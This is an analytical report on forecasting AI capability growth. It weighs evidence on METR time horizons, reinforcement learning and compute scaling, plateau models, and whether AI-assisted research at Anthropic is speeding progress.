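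The episodes of growth above 6% also make reversion look somewhat stronger than it is. An episode is defined to end when growth changes by at least a percentage point, and from such a high rate most large changes are downward. The method could not detect episodes shorter than eight years, and seven of the 28 were still running, so the median length of nine years is not a good guide to how long fast growth lasts.

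The comparisons across all countries and the 3,003 competition series are much less selective, and both show that fast growth tends to fade, but they are also the least like AI. Farmer and Lafond's set of 53 is the nearest thing to a broad sample of technologies, and in it, changes in the pace tended to continue in the same direction from one year to the next. Training computation is closest to AI capability because it is one of the main inputs, and it kept a large part of its speed-up. But it is only one series, and this report's comparison would look quite different if it began in 2012 instead of 1952.

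### Which average would AI return to?

A country's growth rate reverts towards an average that economists can measure from more than a hundred other countries. AI capability has no such comparison group, so forecasters have to take the average from AI's own short history.

The usual choice for the average is METR's doubling time of 196 days, but that figure includes some of the fast years. Before 2024, the doubling time was closer to eight or nine months. The next table repeats the earlier example, with a recent doubling time of 3.6 months and a one-year half-life, for three possible averages.

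| Long-run doubling time | Extra doublings in total | All doublings over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| 8 months | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| 280 days (about 9 months) | 2.9 | 9.4 |

A slower average means less growth overall but more extra doublings, because the pace has further to fall. The horizon after five years differs by a factor of four between the first row and the last.

A series may never have grown at its average rate. From 2001 to 2022, the cost of sequencing a genome halved about every 14 months on average, but it fell much faster than that for four years and more slowly for the other 17. Similarly, if AI capability alternated between fast periods of two years, doubling every 3.6 months, and slow periods of four years, doubling every eight months, its long-run doubling time would be 5.7 months. A forecaster who had seen only one slow period and the start of a fast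 one could not know that long-run figure.

A few years of data also leave a lot of statistical uncertainty about the long-run average. Kwa and colleagues had only 13 models when they first estimated the seven-month doubling time, but the average would be uncertain even with perfect measurements. Suppose the true pace typically differs from its long-run average by one doubling a year, as in the earlier shrinkage example, and half of any excess fades in a year. Seven years would then contain only a few independent swings in the pace, and the standard error of the average would be about 0.57 doublings a year. Around METR's estimate of 1.86 doublings a year, the 95% range for the long-run doubling time would be 4 to 16 months.

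The length of the current fast period also doesn't settle how long it will last. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Two years of steady rise are hard to reconcile with growth whose excess over the average rate has halved every year since then. They are much weaker evidence against a sudden switch to slower growth, since fast periods averaging 1.44 years would last this long more than a fifth of the time.

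The historical average is therefore a weak reason to expect a doubling time of 196 days in particular. A forecaster who predicts a return to that average needs another reason, such as a slowdown in one of the inputs that produced the faster pace.

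## Reasons to expect a slowdown

The inputs most often named are the computing power (compute, for short) that companies spend on reinforcement learning and on letting models think for longer. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage known as pre-training that uses an enormous amount of compute. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it works on a task. Companies have increased reinforcement learning and inference compute very quickly since 2024, and the argument that this can't last has three premises:

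1. The speed-up since 2024 came mostly from increasing these two kinds of compute from a very small base.
2. Neither can grow much faster than total compute for long.
3. Once they stop doing so, progress returns to the pace that growth in total compute supports.

Forecasters who made this argument in early 2026 expected the slowdown to begin that year or the next.

### What drove the speed-up

OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and released o3 only four months later. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* collects evidence that this growth started from a very low level. OpenAI has not published o1's reinforcement learning compute, but the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, cost about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of its pre-training. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,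 wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that by October 2025 companies had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. The reinforcement learning also taught models to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example. In the first reasoning models, more of the improvement came from the longer reasoning than from the training's effect at a fixed reasoning length.

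If this explanation is right, models that can't reason at length should have improved more slowly. A June 2026 study tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and their horizons doubled only about once a year, compared with every three to four months in METR's recent estimates. That is slower even than the pace before 2024. The comparison is imperfect because a model that can't write anything down can't attempt most of METR's longer tasks, so the two horizons measure different kinds of work. The slower improvement also seems to have a different source, since Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that reasoning ability within a single pass through the model has been growing exponentially, apparently without much help from reinforcement learning.

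Models are also strongest where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results fit the explanation. They show that models are weaker at such tasks, but they don't establish that progress on them has been slower.

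In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote that training models to act over many steps might explain the faster growth since 2024, and that it "could also be a one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit". They still thought such training was more likely to raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level, partly because it may need less compute than pre-training to lengthen horizons.

The best objection is that better methods, rather than more compute, produced the gains. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that o1 far outperformed GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics tests without much more training compute. OpenAI had found a better way to train models. If further discoveries drove the later gains, progress need not slow when growth in reinforcement learning compute does.

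A single discovery explains the jump to the first reasoning models well. It is less clear that it explains the steeper growth afterwards, which Epoch AI also found when it analyzed reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. One discovery produces one jump, so steeper growth needs either a steady supply of discoveries or an input that keeps growing. Reinforcement learning compute is an obvious candidate for that input, but companies publish too little about their training to separate its effect from that of improvements in methods and data.

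### Whether longer tasks cost too much

The other half of the first premise is that companies have achieved longer time horizons by using more and more inference compute. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, inference costs money every time someone uses the model. If the cost of an AI's work rises faster than the length of its tasks, the AI eventually becomes more expensive than a person doing the same work.

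Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend in time horizons. Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against the money spent on each task, and divided the cost of reaching each horizon by its length to get an hourly cost. At their cheapest points, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. But hourly costs rose steeply near each model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates.

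Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, replies that costs can rise because models do longer tasks or because they cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Longer tasks should cost more: a model that moves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks might use ten times as much compute, but a person would also cost ten times as much. The model's cost relative to a person would then be unchanged, and the same kind of progress could continue. Growth is unsustainable only if that relative cost keeps rising. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, but he illustrated the point with invented data.

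A later post on LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting*, tested this on METR's results. For each model, it compared the inference cost of completed tasks close in length to the model's 50% horizon with the cost of having a person do them. For current frontier models, inference typically cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The post then counted a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. With no limit, or with limits as tight as one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months.

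The post also explains that Ord's costs were so high because Ord used the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon. That limit has to cover the most expensive successes, including those on tasks much longer than the horizon. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, but Ord's method required a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, the method overestimated costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

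The new figures are subject to some selection bias, because models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. The post also had to estimate costs from total token counts, and METR didn't run all the models with the same software. Still, any such bias would have to grow a lot from one model to the next to hide a strong upward trend. The evidence therefore favours Greenblatt. Models do use far more inference compute per task than they did in 2023, but this doesn't seem to have made them less competitive with people.

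### How long reinforcement learning can outgrow total compute

The second premise follows mostly from arithmetic. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold each year. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the gap between the two would shrink by a factor of 250 each year. DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ operations for reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ in total, at least 170 times as much. At that rate the gap closes in about 11 months, which is why Epoch AI expected the two to converge by 2026.

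As reinforcement learning catches up with pre-training, each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute requires a larger increase in total training compute. The next table shows how quickly this requirement rises if pre-training compute stays the same. The last column shows how long the increase would take if total training compute grew fourfold a year.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pre-training | Increase in total training compute | Time needed |
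|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold | 3 weeks |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold | 5 months |
| From 1 to 10 times | 5.5-fold | 15 months |
| From 10 to 100 times | 9.2-fold | 19 months |

A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached parity. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, with perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left.

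Ord also argued that each increase in reinforcement learning compute improves models only a little. Charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1 show the model's score on a mathematics competition rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take something like 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Combining this with estimates of how inference compares with pre-training, Ord concluded that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Companies had already made one such increase while at most doubling their training costs, but another would cost about a million times as much as a whole training run.

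Companies may reach other limits before they run short of compute. Reinforcement learning needs difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI warned that developers might struggle to find or generate enough of them. Experiments to choose the problems and rewards could also cost much more than the final training run.

Spending on inference is less tightly limited. If a model's work costs 3% of a person's, a company could spend about 33 times as much before the model lost its cost advantage. Greenblatt's illustrative rate for tasks with easily checked answers is one doubling of the horizon for each eightfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, a 33-fold increase would give 1.7 doublings, or about six months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Extra inference spending could therefore delay a slowdown slightly but could not prevent it.

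The strongest reply is that counting raw compute leaves out improvements in training methods. In one study of how reinforcement learning scales, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a common older method, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget, so there may have been many easy improvements left to make. Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and the slopes are estimated from only a few points.

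Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability also falls, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (pieces of text) to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the price of that score fell about threefold in eight months. Benchmarks may exaggerate such savings, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

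Reinforcement learning compute still cannot outgrow total compute indefinitely, so the second premise is very likely true of the inputs. But progress could stay fast for some time after the two converge if each unit of compute keeps yielding more capability, so capability growth need not slow as much as growth in the inputs.

### Whether progress would return to its old pace

Before the speed-up, compute and time horizons grew at similar rates. Compute grew fourfold a year, which is a doubling every six months, and METR's long-run doubling time for the horizon is 196 days, or about six and a half months. If reinforcement learning temporarily raised progress above the rate that total compute supports, we might expect horizon growth to return to roughly its earlier pace.

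The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* objects that the industry has already twice found something new to scale and may well do so again. It adds that even without a new method, better algorithms make compute about three times as effective each year, and better hardware adds another factor of 1.4. Together these give a tenfold increase in effective compute every 1.6 years.

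The figures are a good argument against progress stopping but a weaker one against it slowing down. Algorithms and hardware were also improving before 2024, so the old pace already includes their usual contribution. The doubling time would stay near four months only if algorithms and hardware improved faster than before or companies found something new to scale.

The third premise could fail in another way. After convergence, reinforcement learning would still grow along with total compute. If it lengthens horizons more efficiently than pre-training, as Kwa and colleagues thought it might, each increase in total compute would produce more progress than it did before 2024, and the pace would settle above its old level. If Ord is right that its returns are poor, the pace could settle at the old level or even below it. This is probably the most important disagreement in the argument, and it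 depends on training data that companies keep secret.

The slowdown is also late. Epoch AI's projection implied convergence around the start of 2026, which should have slowed growth through most of the year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of this increase. The assessment covers one company, and reinforcement learning may have taken longer to catch up than Epoch AI expected. Even so, forecasters who have to keep postponing the slowdown should lose some confidence in the argument for it.

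### When growth in total compute slows

Total compute may also stop growing fourfold a year, since companies would have to keep spending far more on chips and data centres to sustain that growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower compute growth would affect METR's trend. This argument is separate from the one about reinforcement learning and would matter even if the recent speed-up were permanent.

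Their model starts with a horizon that depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The growth rate of the horizon is then

horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + algorithm growth)

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute:

algorithm growth ∝ (experimental compute)^λ / (algorithm quality)^β

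A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new improvements get harder to find more quickly. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the top and bottom of this fraction have to grow equally fast. That happens when algorithm growth equals λ/β times the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute, the two equations combine into

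horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × total compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues observe that both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. In the model, this means γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To test whether γ is constant, they needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each in several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally would. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

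A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between model families and benchmarks. The lines flattened a little at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient use of compute for the small ones. Correcting for that raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but come from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive.

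The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. With the paper's figure of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, fourfold annual growth in compute implies a doubling time of about 206 days, close to METR's long-run figure. But to explain the 89-day doubling time since 2024, compute would have to grow about 25-fold a year. Something other than growth in total compute must have produced the speed-up, so we can't use the model to predict whether it will last.

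Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans, as reported by the news site The Information, for their forecast. In those plans, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. They forecast a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of their doublings fall in the slow period. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 14. A milestone two doublings away at that point arrives 14 months late, while one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data could lengthen the delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

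These dates assume a starting doubling time of seven months. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, was five doublings short of a one-month horizon. At METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, those doublings would finish in September 2027, before the planned slowdown in compute begins. The model is more useful for milestones well beyond that, or if the pace has already fallen back.

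The model also assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, the self-sustaining acceleration that Tadepalli studied. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a case where human researchers matter and their number grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI takes over much of the research, the effective number of researchers could grow far faster than that, and the model would no longer apply.

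### Models that predict a plateau

The strongest claim is that progress will soon almost stop. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve, the logistic trend that METR had rejected:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k sets the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, when the horizon reaches half its ceiling and its growth stops accelerating. METR had reported an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper.

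The two answers differ because the teams measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being off by a given factor counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes for this curve, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold is an error of only about three minutes, while a 10% error for GPT-5 is 14 minutes. Measured in minutes, progress from late 2024 to late 2025 looks fairly straight, like the middle of an S-curve.

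Ge and colleagues' main model multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the base model and one for reasoning, which applies only to reasoning models. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They explain past growth in the same way, with reasoning taking over as base models began to level off. On this account, progress would plateau without another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

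The model's typical error was about 14 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential and 5 for the single S-curve. This is weak evidence, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Both of their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's exponential, they calculated every error on the data used for fitting, and METR's exponential was never meant to minimise errors in minutes. The data also covered only 15 frontier AI systems.

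Even with a perfect method, early data would give little information about the ceiling, as METR had warned. Doubling an S-curve's ceiling while moving its inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. The table shows the gap between an S-curve and the exponential it follows at first.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doublings below the exponential |
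|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 |

If individual models scatter around the trend by half a doubling, the gap between an S-curve and an exponential stays within that scatter until the horizon reaches almost 30% of its ceiling. By then, less than two doublings remain. An analyst who fits an S-curve earlier is mostly fitting noise, and may find a ceiling just above the latest models' horizons or one a thousand times higher.

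Later models have ruled out the low ceiling of the single S-curve. The curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025, when it has to lie between o3's 94 minutes in April and GPT-5's 138 minutes in August. That puts the ceiling at roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, had a time horizon of 4.8 hours on the same set of tasks. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's revised tasks, or seven hours with the public tasks excluded.

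The model with two curves predicted more growth, so it is harder to reject. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a seven-month doubling time gives about seven and a half hours in July 2026. With reasoning near its inflection point and base abilities close to levelling off, the horizon could then roughly double once more, to about 15 hours. METR's old tasks are poorly suited to checking this. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and once models can do a test's hardest tasks, their scores level off even if their abilities keep growing.

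Other evidence since July points away from a plateau. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That month's record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to a horizon of at least 57 hours, if the old relationship between the two measures still holds. This estimate is an extrapolation, but it would have to be nearly four times too high to be consistent with a 15-hour ceiling.

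Ge and colleagues could refit their curves to the new data and get a later plateau, and METR's measurements couldn't rule it out. They acknowledge that data alone can't decide between a plateau and continued exponential growth. In their model, the outcome depends on whether researchers find another improvement as large as the one from reasoning, and a curve fitted to past horizons contains no information about that.

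## Reasons to expect the faster pace to last or increase

The newest measurements don't show a slowdown. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks. If the trend were about to flatten, it should have flattened first on the longest tasks, and the old suite had almost none of those.

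Errors in estimated task lengths could distort the latest part of the trend. If METR overestimated the lengths of the new tasks by 50%, the newest models' horizons would be up to 0.6 doublings too long. If the doubling time returned from 3.6 months to 196 days (about 6.4 months), an error of that size could hide the slowdown for about five months, but not for a year. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, in which doubling times barely changed, also found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans widens the confidence intervals on individual horizons by only 14%.

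Models still do worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding, and reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, as Newsroom America notes. The evidence for continued fast progress is therefore good for work that a computer can check, but much weaker for the skills an AI would need to run research by itself. Whether the pace can increase further depends heavily on those skills.

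### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Two weeks before that update, METR reported that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

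The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, at 1.3 to 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the faster pace. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

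Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose which of them rested on redacted material. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence might not have resolved the question.

The published figure also depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Epoch AI's public index provides a rough check. Its record score rose by about 19 points a year between GPT-5 (150 in August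 2025) and Claude Fable 5.2 (174 in November 2026), compared with 14 a year for the whole period since September 2024. That ratio is also about 1.4, but it is weak evidence because the recent rate is based on only two models.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that scores from public models alone fit a simpler explanation, a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with the same slope before and after. That would be a level shift, not a regime change. He rejects this explanation because METR also had scores for unreleased models, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

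A single jump could explain much of the apparent speed-up. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. When a jump comes in the middle of a one-year window, a line fitted to that window overstates the true yearly rise by one and a half times the height of the jump. A jump of 5.8 points would therefore make growth look about 1.6 times as fast as before, even if the underlying pace had not changed. That is close to the estimate of 1.7 and somewhat below 1.9, but inside METR's interval. The case for a lasting change at Anthropic therefore depends on a few unreleased models and on the redacted evidence.

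Anthropic comes close to agreeing with METR. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors it might meet this threshold imminently, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

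### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview came only two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and was far better at hacking. It scored 5.8 points above the trend line, equivalent to about five months of extra progress at the old rate. Estimates of the total gain over those two months range from about six to more than eight months of progress at that rate.

Anthropic compared the slope of its index before and after a break, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on where it placed the break. The range is so wide because one model determines the new slope. If the earlier models lie on the old line, the ratio is roughly

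1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × years from the break to Mythos Preview)

The formula gives a ratio of about 3.6 if the break came two months before Mythos Preview, 1.9 if it came six months before, and 1.4 if it came a year before. The same 5.8 points suggest a larger change of pace when they are spread over less time, so none of these ratios is a good guide to the future.

Writing soon after the release, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

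1. The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after a period behind its competitors.
2. Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it can't keep doing.
3. AI models are learning general skills for long tasks, so progress on such tasks will keep accelerating.
4. AI has made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Benjamin Todd found the first two most plausible. Under either, the old pace should resume, although gains from a larger training run would remain. The other two would make the faster pace last or increase.

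There is some evidence that Anthropic was catching up. When outsiders converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale and compared it with models from every company, it was roughly on trend. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that this comparison and Anthropic's chart both used Anthropic's data. The model was ahead of Anthropic's own trend but close to the trend for the whole industry, as we would expect if Anthropic had been behind. The conversion may have made the score slightly too high, because Anthropic appears to have anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

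Extra compute could also explain most of the jump. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Suppose training compute also rose fivefold, compared with the roughly 1.3-fold rise expected from two months of normal growth. The relationship measured by Whitfill and colleagues implies that the extra compute would lengthen the time horizon by a factor of about 1.9. At five index points per doubling, that would account for roughly 4.5 of the jump's 5.8 points. However, prices are a poor guide to training compute, and a point on Anthropic's index need not equal a point on Epoch AI's. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures found no reliable compute estimates for Anthropic's recent models, but cites leaked information about a new tier of models larger than Opus. It expects that if compute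 was above trend, progress might slow again with later models, though perhaps to a pace still faster than the old one.

Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old line. If AI help had already sped up all of Anthropic's research several times over, Opus 4.7 should probably have scored further above it. The small gap fits better with the idea that Mythos Preview was unusually large.

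Todd hoped METR's time horizon would help settle the question. Based on Anthropic's index, Todd expected a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about six hours, and said the 80% figure was one to watch. But when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it included its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

The later models are the best evidence against a one-off jump. After an outlier or a single oversized training run, growth should have returned to the old rate from the new level. But METR found a somewhat larger speed-up when it included newer internal models, and it ruled out compute growth as the cause over the whole year. Those two explanations may well be right about Mythos Preview and still leave part of the following six months unexplained.

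### Whether AI research can speed itself up

If AI does part of the research that produces better AI, progress can feed on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages, which serve as the premises of the argument:

1. More capable AI gets more research work done.
2. More research work speeds up research as a whole, even if compute grows no faster.
3. Faster research makes AI more capable, even as improvements become harder to find.

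If all three effects are strong enough, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Weaker effects could still keep progress above its old pace without making it accelerate forever.

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

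A simple model of this kind raises coding and all other work each to the power of its share of the job, then multiplies the two. If coding is a third of the job, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If half the code now being merged is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output grows by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

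Anthropic's staff report larger gains. Todd relays surveys in which the typical researcher felt twice as productive with Opus 4.6 and four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for the second figure to be true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in thinking and meetings. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and estimated the true figure at about 1.6 times. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

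METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the speedup from a newer model by experiment rather than relying on impressions. Researchers randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). People with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain over a model released earlier the same year. But the experiment was a pilot on a single task with a clear number to improve, the kind of task where AI is strongest. OpenAI's and Google's internal data, which imply much shorter time horizons on everyday work, suggest a smaller gain across the whole job.

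### How far compute holds research back

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and they don't get more of it because AI writes code faster. This is the main objection to the feedback argument. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour and experimental compute matter equally, so better algorithms arrive at a rate proportional to the square root of labour. The rest of AI progress comes from larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing as before and supplies a share c of the old rate of progress, then

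overall speed-up = c + (1 − c) × √(labour speed-up)

| Labour speed-up | Algorithms improve faster by | Overall, if compute supplied a third of progress | Overall, if compute supplied half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |

Greenblatt's estimate for the spring would therefore barely change the pace of progress, and even the staff's own figure of a fourfold labour speed-up would not double it. Doubling the pace would take a speed-up of about six to nine times, or five to seven times if AI is responsible for only 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses.

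That is a large claim to accept on evidence that outsiders can't see. However, Anthropic's staff now report a speed-up of about 12 times with internal models, according to Cotra, who thinks the true figure may be around 10. Alternatively, AI may explain less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or compute may constrain research less than this model assumes.

In a stronger form of the objection, the slower-growing input sets the pace and extra labour makes almost no difference. Whitfill and colleagues assumed this in the forecast described in the previous section, where only experimental compute improves algorithms. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out this stronger form, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled when labour had sped up and compute growth had not. The inference is sound if METR is right that AI caused the faster progress, but METR's reasons for thinking so are redacted.

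Compute may still hold research back, but only once labour has sped up much further. Davidson considers this milder version of the argument more plausible. Some discoveries may also work only in very large training runs. If much of past progress depended on such discoveries, no number of AI researchers could replace growth in compute.

Higher revenue pays for more compute, so total compute might grow faster than AI companies planned. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But much of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Combined growth could slow again once Anthropic can no longer gain customers from competitors. Todd also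 noted that the price of renting compute rose 30% over four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. That suggests strong demand for AI, but it also means that each dollar buys fewer experiments.

### Why the speed-up has to keep growing

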